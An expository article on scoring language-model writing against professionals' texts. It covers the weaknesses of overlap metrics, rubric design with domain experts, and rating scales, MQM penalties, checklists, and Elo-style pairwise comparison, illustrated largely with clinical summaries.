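# Expert Rating of Language-Model Text Against a Human Baseline

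## What it means to rate a text against a human baseline

Expert rating against a human baseline measures how well a language model (a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that writes text on request) does a real writing task. Researchers give the same task to the model and to a person who does such work for a living, whose text is the human baseline. A panel of experts, people with training or work experience in the field, then scores both texts on the same criteria without knowing who or what wrote them. The gap on a criterion is the baseline's score minus the model's, so a positive gap means the person did better.

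The method suits tasks that have many good answers. An arithmetic problem has one answer, which a computer can check. But two competent physicians will write different discharge summaries for the same patient, and both may do a good job of telling the patient's family doctor what happened in the hospital and what to do next. A summary can also be accurate but useless, for instance if it omits the one blood test that matters.

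### Why counting shared words falls short

A cheap alternative to expert rating is to have a computer compare the model's text with a reference text, which is written by a human and treated as the right answer without being rated itself. The best-known scores are BLEU, which comes from machine translation, and ROUGE, the most widely used in research on summaries. Both count the n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that appear in both texts. BLEU measures the share of the model's n-grams that also occur in the reference text, with a penalty for texts that are too short. ROUGE-N, in its usual form, combines that share with the share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the model's text. ROUGE-L instead uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

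Suppose ibuprofen has harmed a patient's kidneys, and the reference text reads "Stop ibuprofen and start paracetamol". A model that writes "Stop paracetamol and start ibuprofen" gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score of 1.0, because ROUGE-1 compares single words and the two sentences use the same five. A model that writes "Switch the patient from ibuprofen to paracetamol" recommends the right treatment but shares only two words with the reference, so it scores 2 × 2 / (5 + 7), or 0.33. ROUGE-L accounts for word order but still scores the dangerous sentence higher, at 0.6 against 0.33. In a two-hundred-word letter, one swapped drug name would hardly change the score.

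Good human writers also do badly on these scores. *References Matter* (2025) scored human summaries of the same document against each other and found average ROUGE-L values between 25 and 29 out of 100 on three datasets. Swapping one set of human references for another often changed how BLEU and ROUGE ranked the competing systems. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) reports that three ChatGPT and Claude translations of the ancient physician Galen's Greek got near-perfect marks of 95.7 to 97.9 from human evaluators but BLEU scores of 9 to 18 percent. Galen's Greek allows many readings and the comparison lacked multiple reference translations, which probably lowered the BLEU scores further.

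Automatic scores and expert ratings sometimes rank a model and human writers in opposite order. Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, trained Llama-2, a 2023 model, to write the notes that emergency departments use to hand patients over to a ward. The model's notes scored 0.322 on ROUGE-2, an automatic metric, and the physicians' own notes scored 0.088. Three emergency physicians then rated both notes for fifty patients and scored the physicians' notes higher on every criterion, including correctness (4.90 to 4.52 out of 5) and readability (4.64 to 4.00). The rankings differed because the research team had cleaned up the reference notes itself and trained the model on 1,500 others of the same kind, so the model had learned a style that the working physicians had not.

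Word-overlap scores vary in how well they track expert opinion. *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports correlations with expert opinion between -0.17 and 0.45 for BLEU, ROUGE-L and three similar scores. For reports on cone-beam CT scans, *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD* (2026) found that higher BLEU and ROUGE-L went with fewer omissions (correlations of -0.45 to -0.48) and, more weakly, with fewer incorrect statements (-0.32 to -0.36). The link with omissions is probably stronger because a missing finding removes several words from a report, while a wrong one may change only one. In *MedHELM* (2025), a large set of medical tests for language models, ROUGE-L reached an agreement of 0.36 with clinicians' ratings, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. Overlap scores can therefore help flag possible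 problems in fields with formulaic reports, but they are a poor measure of whether a report is correct.

In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. About 95% used automatic scores, while the share with any human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. In fifty papers they checked by hand, at most 36% of the mentions of an automatic score included the quality it was supposed to measure.

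### A study from start to finish

In a made-up example, a hospital wants to know whether a model can write its discharge summaries. The researchers pick forty recent admissions and define the task as using the ward notes, laboratory results and medication list to write one page that a family doctor can act on. They run the model once per patient and use that output, because choosing the best of five attempts would partly measure the judgment of the person choosing. The human baseline is the letter that the treating physician wrote about the same patient.

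Next the researchers remove names and layout that would reveal the author, and shuffle the order within each pair. Two physicians who never treated the patient read both letters alongside the notes. They mark each letter from 1 to 5 on each criterion in the rubric, the full list of criteria with scoring instructions. For each criterion, the researchers average the marks and subtract the model's average from the baseline's.

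*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries for 292 discharges from one week in April 2025 at a university hospital in Groningen. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now several generations old, wrote a second summary for each discharge, and two clinicians from a pool of eight rated each pair blind. The median mark for completeness was 5.0 for the physicians and 4.5 for the model. The model scored half a point higher on conciseness, and both scored 5.0 on correctness. Both had a total of 14 out of 15.

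Although the model's and the physicians' letters received equal total scores, both raters said they would trust the physician's letter in routine use in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%. Twenty of the model's letters scored 2 or less for completeness, and ten of those lacked an account of the clinical course. The model's letters averaged 124 words and the physicians' 204, which probably explains why the model scored worse for completeness and better for conciseness. The marks for correctness deserve some caution, because the raters did not have the full patient records and could not have caught every plausible fabrication.

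### Human baseline and reference text

A human-written reference text becomes a human baseline when someone rates it. In WMT, a yearly comparison of machine translation systems, annotators mark errors in the human reference translation just as they do in each system's output. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reexamined those annotations and found that the human translation ranked first for five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023. In 2024 it ranked first for none of three. The four human translations that year, two of them for English to German, placed second, sixth, eighth and ninth. Annotators marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of the human segments, depending on the language pair.

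Nobody could have learned this by using the translations only as references. A system can outscore a human baseline but not a reference text, because the best it can do against a reference is copy it, and any improvement counts as a deviation. *References Matter* also had three master's students blindly rate human and model summaries of the same documents. Claude 3.5 scored 4.75 out of 5 for coherence and the humans 4.54, even though researchers use those human summaries as references.

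Rating the human text also gives the model's marks a scale. A 4.5 for completeness sounds excellent until the physicians get a 5.0.

### A gap on one criterion and an overall preference

Researchers often also ask the panel the simpler question of which of two texts they would rather have. The model's win rate is the share of these pairwise comparisons that its text wins. A win rate and a gap measure different things and can lead to different conclusions. Suppose the panel at the fictional hospital returns these marks.

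| Criterion | Human baseline | Model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0.0 |
| Follow-up instructions | 4.7 | 3.6 | +1.1 |
| Conciseness | 3.8 | 4.7 | −0.9 |
| Readability | 3.9 | 4.8 | −0.9 |
| Total | 17.0 | 17.7 | −0.7 |

The model has the higher total score, and if the panel also prefers its letter in 24 of the 40 pairs, with no ties, its win rate is 60%. A hospital that looked only at those two figures would switch to the model. But the model's letters are weak on what the family doctor has to do next, and the letter for the patient with damaged kidneys omits the blood test that would show whether the kidneys are recovering. Pleasant prose elsewhere does not make up for that. The average of 3.6 also doesn't show how the marks are spread. It could come from 24 letters marked 4 and 16 marked 3, or from 34 marked 4, two marked 2 and four marked 1. In the second case,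 four patients go home without instructions.

In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) had two models from November 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GPT-5.1, write the first senior ward-round record for 256 poisoned patients. Three senior emergency physicians rated these records and the physician-written originals blind. DeepSeek's records scored higher in total, 24.14 out of 25 against 23.86 for the original records, because of their lists of alternative diagnoses and their prognoses. The original records scored higher on diagnosis, 4.86 to 4.69, and averaged 0.68 omissions each against 1.62 in DeepSeek's. Eight of DeepSeek's records contained errors that could do permanent harm or worse, compared with five of GPT-5.1's and two of the original records. Zhu and colleagues report that difference as significant (P = .02), but a chi-squared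 test on those counts gives a P of about .16, so the difference in omissions is the firmer finding.

A model can also nearly tie with human writers on one criterion and lose clearly on others. *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 105 researchers to compare drafts of literature reviews and turned their choices into chess-style ratings. On whether citations supported the claims, GPT-5.2 trailed the human drafts by 29 points, which on the usual chess scale means losing about 54 comparisons in 100. It trailed by 249 points on the quality of its suggestions for further research, or about 81 losses in 100, and by 220 points on overall usefulness.

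Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, found a mismatch in the other direction. Emergency physicians rated one-sentence patient summaries by GPT-4o above those by physicians on all three criteria, including accuracy (4.18 to 3.40). Yet they preferred the model's sentence in only 50.5% of the 99 cases and the physician's in 38.4%, with the rest ties. Excluding ties, the model's win rate was 56.8%, with a confidence interval of 46.4% to 66.7%, so an even split is possible. In their comments, the raters credited the physicians' sentences with more contextual nuance. None of the criteria covered this directly, which may explain why the model did less well on preference than on the ratings.

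### What an exam cannot show, and what a panel costs

Language models get near-perfect marks on medical licensing exams, but *MedHELM* starts from the view that those marks reflect clinical work poorly. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) cites a review in which 5% of 519 studies of models in medicine used data from real patient care. An exam question supplies the relevant facts, whereas the writer of a discharge summary has to find them in a pile of notes, and GPT-4o failed at this step in Groningen.

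Comparing a model's work with a human's can also show why the work would disappoint the person who ordered it, which an exam score does little to explain. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare models' work with that of experienced colleagues on tasks from 44 occupations. Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 lost most often because they had not followed the instructions, and GPT-5 mainly because of formatting errors. Unlike an exam score, a win rate also remains informative once models reach the top of the scale, because researchers can always substitute a stronger baseline.

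Rating texts against a human baseline takes a lot of expert time. In *GDPval*, one blind comparison took over an hour on average. Each model made three attempts at each of 220 tasks, and three experts graded each attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, which would take one person more than a working year. Ranking several texts in one sitting would reduce that time. Producing the human baseline also takes about 1,540 hours, at the benchmark's average of seven hours per task.

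Shorter texts take less time to rate. In the poisoning study, three physicians each rated three records for each of 256 patients, for a total of 2,304 readings. At an assumed five minutes per reading, that is 192 hours. Researchers can reuse the human texts when a new model comes out, but raters still have to read everything the new model writes.

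## How the criteria are chosen and defined

A panel can only find a gap on a criterion that is in its rubric. If the researchers at the fictional hospital had left follow-up instructions out of their rubric, the model's letters would have outscored the physicians' by 14.1 points to 12.3, with no sign of a problem in the marks.

### Four kinds of criterion

Most criteria belong to one of four kinds. A rater of discharge letters might have to answer one question of each kind.

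| Kind | What it covers | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| General text quality | How well the text reads, whatever its subject | Does the letter repeat information without need? |
| Agreement with a source | Whether the text matches the material behind it and keeps what matters | Does every dose in the letter match the medication list? |
| Domain conventions | The form, terminology and content that practitioners expect | Does the letter refer to drugs by their generic names? |
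| Requirements of the single task | What this text has to do for this reader or this case | Does the letter ask the family doctor to recheck the patient's kidneys? |

General text quality covers fluency, repetition and generation errors. Repetition is needless restating of words, phrasing or content, within one letter or across hundreds of letters by the same writer. A rater who reads a single letter will miss repetition across letters. Generation errors are visible faults such as broken grammar, an unfinished sentence or a letter that contradicts itself. Agreement with a source includes factual consistency and omissions. Factual consistency means that every claim agrees with the source material or with established fact. An omission is something the task required that the text leaves out. Researchers often write a single task's requirements as a checklist of yes-or-no questions, specific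 to that task or even to one patient.

These questions demand different things of the rater. Any careful reader can spot a repeated paragraph from the letter alone, but checking a dose also takes the medication list, and judging a convention takes experience of the work. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form for recording how an evaluation was run, requires researchers to state for each criterion whether raters judge a text in its own right, against the input, or against some outside standard. Researchers also record the type of quality and the aspect of the text being judged.

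The kinds of criteria also overlap. If a letter leaves out the kidney test, a rater could call that an omission (the test was in the notes), a breach of convention (such letters usually list outstanding tests) or an unmet requirement of the task. A rubric with an item for each would penalize the writer three times for one mistake. Researchers need to decide which item a fault belongs under and tell the raters.

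### Seven criteria for clinical summaries

*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Summarization Tasks in the Medical Domain* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reviews how people rate model-written summaries of patient records and sorts the criteria it found into seven groups.

| Criterion | What raters look for | Works cited |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Information that does not follow from the record | 7 |
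| Omission | Missing facts or decisions that a medical professional would have included | 2 |
| Revision | How much editing the summary needs to meet a set standard | 1 |
| Faithfulness/confidence | Whether the summary keeps the record's content and its degree of certainty | 3 |
| Bias/harm | Biased content, or information that could harm the patient | 3 |
| Groundedness | The quality of the source-based evidence behind the summary | 2 |
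| Fluency | Coherence, readability, grammar and correct use of words | 4 |

Hallucination, faithfulness to the record and evidence are hard to keep apart, since an invented allergy is a fault under all three. Revision differs from the other criteria because it measures the work of repairing a summary, which any of the other faults could add to. Fluency combines at least four qualities in one score, and Croxford and colleagues note that evaluators often assume it is adequate and concentrate on content.

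The counts are small and come from a narrative review, but the imbalance between hallucination and omission is worrying. GPT-4o in Groningen and DeepSeek on the poisoned patients both fell short through omissions, which a study that looked only for invented facts would have missed. The review describes three older instruments for judging physicians' own notes, and these do better on omission because all three put weight on missing diagnoses. One of them, the nine-question PDQI-9, also covers organisation, a matter of convention that none of the seven groups names.

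Croxford and colleagues found that many clinical rubrics come with too little information about how they were developed for anyone to judge whether they are valid.

### Asking the experts

Experts can usually judge whether a letter is good faster than they can explain why. Researchers therefore interview them, or collect documents they have written or corrected, and draft criteria from what they find.

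A structured form helps experts describe their writing tasks. For *Dolomites*, Malaviya, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) recruited 266 people from 25 fields, all with formal education and at least three years of work in their field. Each described two writing tasks from their own job as if teaching a novice. The form had spaces for the objective, the procedure, the material the writer starts from, the sections the writer must produce, and notes on good practice and common mistakes. The team then removed unsuitable tasks, leaving 519.

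Filling in such a form leads experts to state requirements they might otherwise think too obvious to mention. The biology expert who described a protocol for a toxicity assay (a test of how poisonous a substance is) asked for a complete list of materials, numbered steps, and at least a paragraph on how to treat the data. These all become yes-or-no questions with little rewording. The legal expert who described a written opinion asked for a "balanced analysis" of possible outcomes, which needs a clearer definition because two lawyers may well disagree about what counts as balanced.

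Three experts reviewed each task in the DoLoMiTes collection after another expert had written it, and they judged about 76% of the tasks likely to come up in their field. They rated how realistic, complex, time-consuming and useful the tasks were, but not whether the list of required sections was right. Each set of requirements therefore reflects one expert's view of the task.

One person's account can be idiosyncratic, so somebody has to settle differences between experts before the scoring starts. In a smaller study, *Comparing Criteria Development Across Domain Experts, Lay Users, and Models*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) interviewed five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and people who had been clients of a dietitian or a tutor. They asked them to write criteria for a chatbot's answers to questions in nutrition or algebra, and gave GPT-4o the same task. For a question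 about breakfast cereal and blood sugar, one dietitian wanted breakfasts with at least 8 grams of protein per serving. Another wanted cereals with at least 10% of the daily value, which for protein in the United States is 5 grams. A cereal with 6 grams, eaten on its own, would meet only the second criterion.

The dietitians' criteria were far more specific than anyone else's. Three of the five wanted the chatbot to ask the client about weight-loss goals before giving advice. A lay user asked for "high fiber foods", and GPT-4o wrote that the explanation should include "potential cereal substitutions", which almost any answer would do. The teachers wanted an answer to explain why two speeds should be added together, whereas GPT-4o's criterion was "clear reasoning and verification of each step". Before seeing any answers, all five teachers wrote criteria about accuracy, but only one lay user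 did.

Lay users raised points that experts missed. They wanted short answers, headings, price comparisons and diagrams, and in algebra they cared more than the experts did about whether the chatbot pointed out the student's mistake. No teacher wrote a criterion about diagrams. GPT-4o mostly turned the wording of the prompt into criteria, but it also wrote the only one about the student's school year.

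The study did not use these criteria to rate texts, so it does not show whose criteria give better ratings. But a rubric developed only by hospital physicians may leave out what makes a letter usable for the family doctor who reads it.

### From wishes to scorable items

In *ExpertLongBench*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025) built rubrics for eleven tasks in nine fields, including court-case summaries and clinical notes. They designed the rubrics for six tasks with experts. For the other five, they broke an existing evaluation protocol into finer items. The rubrics range from five items for describing a protein to 41 for a lawyer's statement of facts. The rubric for court-case summaries has 26 items and took the experts more than ten hours to design.

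The rubric's items are things that a reader can look for in the text. For example, a case summary for lawyers must identify the cause of action (the legal ground for suing), the statute or constitutional provision behind it, and the remedy the plaintiff wants. Asking whether the summary is "useful" would leave each rater to decide alone what it should include.

In CLEAR, the scoring method that goes with these rubrics, a language model copies out whatever a text contains for each item. Ruan and colleagues do the same with a text written by a human expert, and another model compares the two item by item. The tested models, from 2024 and early 2025, produced something for over 67% of the required items, but the best of them averaged only 26.8% on a score that also requires the content to match the expert's. A checklist with the question "Does the summary state the remedy?" would have given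 them far too much credit. The item needs to be "Does the summary state the remedy correctly?", and the rater needs something to check the answer against, such as the expert's text in CLEAR.

Some teams write separate criteria for each input. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), gives the example of HealthBench, for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 medical conversations, or about ten per conversation. Such criteria can catch the omission of a blood test that matters for a particular patient, but the researchers have to pay for new ones whenever they add a case.

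Draft items often need splitting. Suppose an item reads "The medication list is correct and explains every change", and a letter has all the doses right but gives no reasons for the changes. One rater fails it and another gives it 3 out of 5. The researchers cannot tell whether the raters disagree about the letter or the item. With separate items for the doses and the reasons, they can. Chen and colleagues include decomposability, meaning that criteria stand as separate units, among the four properties that define a rubric. Splitting can also skew the total score. If the medication list ends up with twelve items and the diagnosis with one, an unweighted total mostly measures the medication list.

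*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) gives five descriptions of grammaticality that vary in detail. The simplest is "whether the target text is grammatical". Fuller versions tell the rater to judge this regardless of the text's content and meaning, and list examples such as tense errors and wrong prepositions. Another describes what earns a 5 and what earns a 4. The instruction to disregard content is probably the most valuable addition for an expert panel, because a physician who finds a wrong dose in a text may also mark down its grammar.

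### Pilot scoring and revision

Before the main rating begins, a few experts try the draft criteria on a small batch of texts. The researchers look for criteria on which the experts' ratings differ widely, and for complaints that no criterion covers.

Reading texts changes what people ask for, an effect known as criteria drift. When Szymanski and colleagues showed participants three answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini, hardly anyone withdrew a criterion, but they wrote many new ones. Dietitians wrote an average of 22 criteria from the prompts alone and 26 after seeing the answers, and teachers went from 14 to 19. The paper reports that experts generally wrote more criteria than lay users, but by its counts for algebra, lay users wrote one more than experts at each stage.

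Many of the experts' additions concerned layout and readability, which they had neglected at first. Others filled real gaps, such as when a dietitian noticed that an answer did not mention allergens. But some lay users and GPT-4o added a criterion about staying hydrated because one of the answers had mentioned it. With that criterion in the rubric, a dietitian who writes a sound answer without mentioning water loses a mark that a model gets for happening to mention it. A pilot that uses only model texts can bias a rubric toward models in this way, or against them if the experts add an item for every fault that annoys them. It is safer to pilot on a mixture of human and model texts, then finalize the rubric and score texts that were not in the pilot.

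Revising a rubric with experts is also difficult. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) reports on twelve weeks, from June to August 2025, that one of the researchers spent inside a US university team building a chatbot to advise lecturers on their teaching. The three developers first drafted criteria from online guides to good practice and found the result too generic. They then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid teaching experts, for a total of nine expert-hours.

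The experts edited the draft, mainly by making the items more descriptive. Then they reviewed the chatbot's answers alongside scores from a model judge, a language model that scores texts in place of people. Where they disagreed with the scores, they reworded items and adjusted scales. These edits stayed small because nobody could rerun the judge on the spot to see whether a new wording helped. Finally, the experts tried the chatbot themselves, which led to no major changes. Several had trouble remembering to judge the criteria and not the chatbot, and one wished the team had sent the draft beforehand.

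All the workshops started from the developers' draft, which may be another reason the experts changed so little. The same could happen with the cheaper method that Chen and colleagues describe, in which a model writes the first draft and experts correct it. Experts who start from scratch, as the dietitians did, are more likely to notice what a generic list lacks. However, the ethnographic study covered only one team and did not measure whether the revised criteria led to better ratings.

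The team later asked experts to rate whole conversations, found this too tedious for them, and had the developers do it instead. The developers also dropped criteria on which nearly every score was perfect, because these could not separate their chatbot from a standard GPT model. That makes sense when choosing between two systems, but in a comparison with a human baseline it would discard findings, such as the tie between physicians and GPT-4o on correctness in Groningen, or a model's failure on some criterion for one patient in a hundred.

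### One name for several qualities

Researchers usually report a criterion under a one-word name, and the names are unreliable. Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, reviewed 165 papers from 2000 to 2019 that contained 478 evaluations of single criteria. The papers used 204 names for these criteria, and some names, such as "readability", did not mean the same thing in every paper. When the team grouped the evaluations by what the raters had judged, they found 71 distinct criteria.

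The count of 71 criteria is uncertain. For 279 of the 478 evaluations, the papers did not define what the raters were judging, so the team of nine specialists had to infer it. They often inferred different things, even with written guidelines. In their second test, agreement was between 0.12 and 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An ordinary reader would probably also struggle to tell what these papers measured.

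Studies use "fluency" to mean different things. *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021) reports that nearly half of the criteria called "fluency" actually measured grammaticality or naturalness. A stiff sentence with perfect grammar would score high in a study that rated grammaticality and low in one that rated naturalness.

Inconsistency in how criteria are named and defined has grown with the field. *Order in the Evaluation Court* (Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed papers from 2020 to 2025 and found 7,418 different strings naming criteria, some of them artifacts of automatic extraction. A model sorted the strings into 117 criteria. Most of these came from *QCET*, a standard list by Belz, Mille and colleagues, who had complained in 2024 that researchers were still using widely differing names and definitions.

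The same term can name different criteria. "Consistency" alone was grouped under a text's agreement with itself, "factual consistency" under truth about the world, and "faithfulness" under agreement with the input. But many researchers who write about summaries use "factual consistency" to mean agreement with the input. If a patient's notes wrongly record a penicillin allergy and the letter repeats it, the letter is factually consistent in their sense but false. Papers in the sample also used the automatic score BLEU to measure different things, namely coherence, retained content or relevance.

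The model that sorted the criteria saw only their names, so it would have put a criterion called "fluency" under fluency even if the paper used the word to mean grammaticality. The 2026 analysis is therefore better evidence that papers use different names for one quality than that they use one name for different qualities. The work of Howcroft and colleagues is stronger evidence for the second claim, because they read the definitions where papers gave them.

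Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, propose that researchers adopt standard names with fixed definitions for quality criteria. Until they do, the question raters answered is the best guide to what a study measured. Howcroft and colleagues examined 478 evaluations, and the papers reporting 311 of them did not print this question.

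## How experts record their judgements

Raters usually score each criterion on a scale, mark every error, go through a checklist, or say which of two texts is better. The same raters reading the same two texts can favour the human baseline in one of these formats and the model in another.

In an invented example, a woman has surgery for a broken hip and goes home on a blood thinner. Her physician and a model each write a 400-word summary for her family doctor, and five raters read both without knowing who wrote which. The physician's summary leaves out the dates for stopping the blood thinner and removing the stitches. The model's summary gives both dates but doubles the dose of her blood-pressure tablets.

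### Rating scales

Each figure in the table below is the average of the five raters' scores from 1 to 5, and the last row also averages across the criteria.

| Criterion | Physician | Model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 5.0 | 2.8 | +2.2 |
| Completeness | 4.2 | 4.6 | −0.4 |
| Follow-up instructions | 3.6 | 4.6 | −1.0 |
| Conciseness | 4.6 | 3.8 | +0.8 |
| Readability | 4.6 | 4.2 | +0.4 |
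| Mean | 4.4 | 4.0 | +0.4 |

The physician's average score is 0.4 higher. Averaging the scores assumes that all five criteria matter equally and that every step on the scale is the same size. But a rater may see the step from 2 to 3 as the difference between a dangerous summary and a usable one, and the step from 4 to 5 as minor polish.

Raters also use the numbers differently. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) notes that the same rating can mean different things to different people. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), where experts judged aesthetic quality, one expert's scores averaged 2.30 and another's 3.65. The share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81% across experts.

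If a harsh rater read only the model's texts and a lenient one only the physicians', the study would find a gap even between identical texts. Studies usually avoid this by having every rater score both, so that each rater's harshness cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Researchers can also subtract each rater's own average from their scores and divide by the rater's standard deviation (the typical distance of the scores from that average). A 4 then becomes +1 if the rater averages 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and −1 if the rater averages 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Neither method helps with a rater who gives every acceptable text a 5, because those scores don't distinguish the better acceptable texts from the worse ones.

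### Error spans and the MQM formula

An error span is a stretch of text that a rater highlights and labels with an error type and a severity. *Large Language Models as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with a single score. A reader can't tell what to fix in a weather forecast from a faithfulness score of 0.81, but a marked span can show which phrase contradicts the data.

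The standard scheme for marking errors, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), comes from translation. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) sets out its current form. MQM has seven broad classes of error, such as accuracy, which divide into types such as mistranslation and omission. A team picks the types it needs and gives each a weight. It might weight accuracy above style for a contract and do the reverse for an advertisement. The default severity multipliers are 0 for a neutral remark, 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one.

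Penalty total = the sum, over all errors, of severity multiplier × type weight

Raw score = 100 − 100 × penalty total ÷ number of words

*Automatic Calculation & Follow-Up Stage* (2025), a guide to the scheme, gives an example with ten minor errors of weight 1 and two major errors of weight 2. The minor errors add 10 penalty points and the major errors add 2 × 5 × 2 = 20, for a total of 30.

In the hip patient's case, the raters agree on three minor errors in the physician's summary, all clumsy phrases. They find four minor errors in the model's summary and one major one, the wrong dose. With every error type given a weight of 1, the physician's penalty total is 3 and the model's is 4 + 5 = 9. Each summary is 400 words long, so the rates are 0.75 and 2.25 penalty points per 100 words.

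The raw scores, 99.25 and 97.75, look almost the same. Lommel and colleagues describe a calibrated version that makes such scores easier to read. The team decides how many penalty points per 1,000 words it will tolerate and what score counts as a pass. Suppose it tolerates 20 points and sets the pass mark at 90. Each point per 1,000 words then lowers the score by (100 − 90) ÷ 20 = 0.5. The physician's 7.5 points per 1,000 words give a score of 96.25, which passes, and the model's 22.5 give 88.75, which fails.

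The weights are conventions that differ between studies. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), a large study of translation, dropped the critical level and gave only 0.1 points to minor punctuation errors and 25 to a passage too garbled to mark up. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) sets a critical error at 10 points, while *LQM* (2026) sets it at 25. If the raters called the doubled dose critical, the model's summary would score 3.5 penalty points per 100 words with the 10-point weight and 7.25 with the 25-point weight. The physician's summary would still do better under any of these weights, because the model's summary also has more minor errors.

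The choice of denominator may matter less. *Text-Only vs. Image-Aware VLM Judges for Manga Translation Evaluation* (2026), which also counts penalty points per 100 words, found differences in the same direction when it divided by segments or source characters instead.

A score based on a single 400-word text is unreliable. Lommel and colleagues cite work in which a translation rating only became stable above 200 sentences, or about 3,400 words. Reaching that length would take eight or nine 400-word summaries from each writer. They also doubt that tolerance for errors grows in proportion to length. One large buyer of translations told them that it would fail a one-page sample for a single major mistranslation, but a seven-page sample for three or four rather than seven.

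Raters who see one text at a time also miss errors. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, measured how consistently professional translators marked the same mistake when it occurred in two translations of one passage. Consistency was 27% for Chinese to English and 45% for English to German when the translators saw the translations separately, and 68% and 79% when they saw them side by side. If a rater marks an error in the model's text but misses the same error in the human's, the model's text is rated worse for a mistake that both contain.

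### Checklists

An expert using a checklist judges "whether" a text meets each item, while an expert using a rating scale judges "how much", in the words of Chen and colleagues. Suppose the hospital's checklist for this patient has eight items. The physician's summary meets six, or 75%, and misses the two dates. The model's summary meets seven, or 87.5%, and misses only the item on correct doses.

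An unweighted checklist counts a wrong dose and a missing date for the stitches as equally bad. Suppose the hospital gives the doses a weight of 5, the date for stopping the blood thinner a weight of 2, and each of the other six items a weight of 1, for a total of 13. The physician's summary now scores 10 out of 13 (77%), and the model's scores 8 (62%). The weights alone reversed the result, so the researchers should set them before anyone sees the texts.

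Some checklists also subtract points. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used checklists that lawyers had written for Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms. Each awards points for elements of substance, structure and style, and deducts them for invented facts or irrelevant material. Without deductions, a writer can score higher by including everything that might be on the list.

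### Pairwise comparison and Elo-style points

In the pairwise comparison, three of the five raters pick the model's summary, so its win rate is 60%, with no ties.

When there are more than two writers, researchers usually combine the choices using the Bradley-Terry model. The model gives each writer a positive number for strength and uses these numbers to predict how often one writer will beat another. According to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), Zermelo introduced the model in 1929 and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

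Probability that A beats B = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

If the physician has a strength of 2 and the model a strength of 3, the model should win 3 ÷ 5 of the time, as it did. If a junior doctor has a strength of 1, the model should beat the junior doctor in three comparisons out of four, even if no rater has compared the two. Real votes don't fit the strengths this exactly, so a computer searches for the strengths that make the observed votes most likely. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) counts a tie as half a win for each side and adds a small penalty for extreme strengths. Without the penalty, a writer who won every comparison would get an infinite strength.

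Most leaderboards convert strengths into points like those for chess players, known as Elo ratings.

Difference in points = 400 × log₁₀(probability of winning ÷ probability of losing)

The model's lead over the physician is 400 × log₁₀(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 70 points. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so predictions are the same whether ratings are centred on 1000, as in *ArtifactArena* (2026), or on 1500, as in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*.

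The 400 is also a convention, and studies use it differently. On the chess scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or winning 91% of comparisons. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) uses natural logarithms instead, so a lead of 400 points means winning only 73%. The model's 60% would be a lead of 162 points on that scale. A lead in points is therefore hard to interpret unless the study states its formula.

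Five votes are also far too few. If the two summaries were equally good and each rater chose at random, the model would still get three or more votes half the time. A 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from about 15% to 95%, or from about 300 points behind to 500 points ahead.

A pairwise comparison doesn't show whether either text is good. When Zhao and colleagues compared literature reviews, they addressed this by letting raters choose A, B, a tie, or "Both Bad". Raters answered separately for each of five criteria, so the comparisons also show where a draft is weak.

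### Why the formats disagree

| Format | Physician | Model | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating, out of 5 | 4.4 | 4.0 | Physician |
| Penalty points per 100 words | 0.75 | 2.25 | Physician |
| Checklist items met, of 8 | 6 | 7 | Model |
| Raters who prefer it, of 5 | 2 | 3 | Model |

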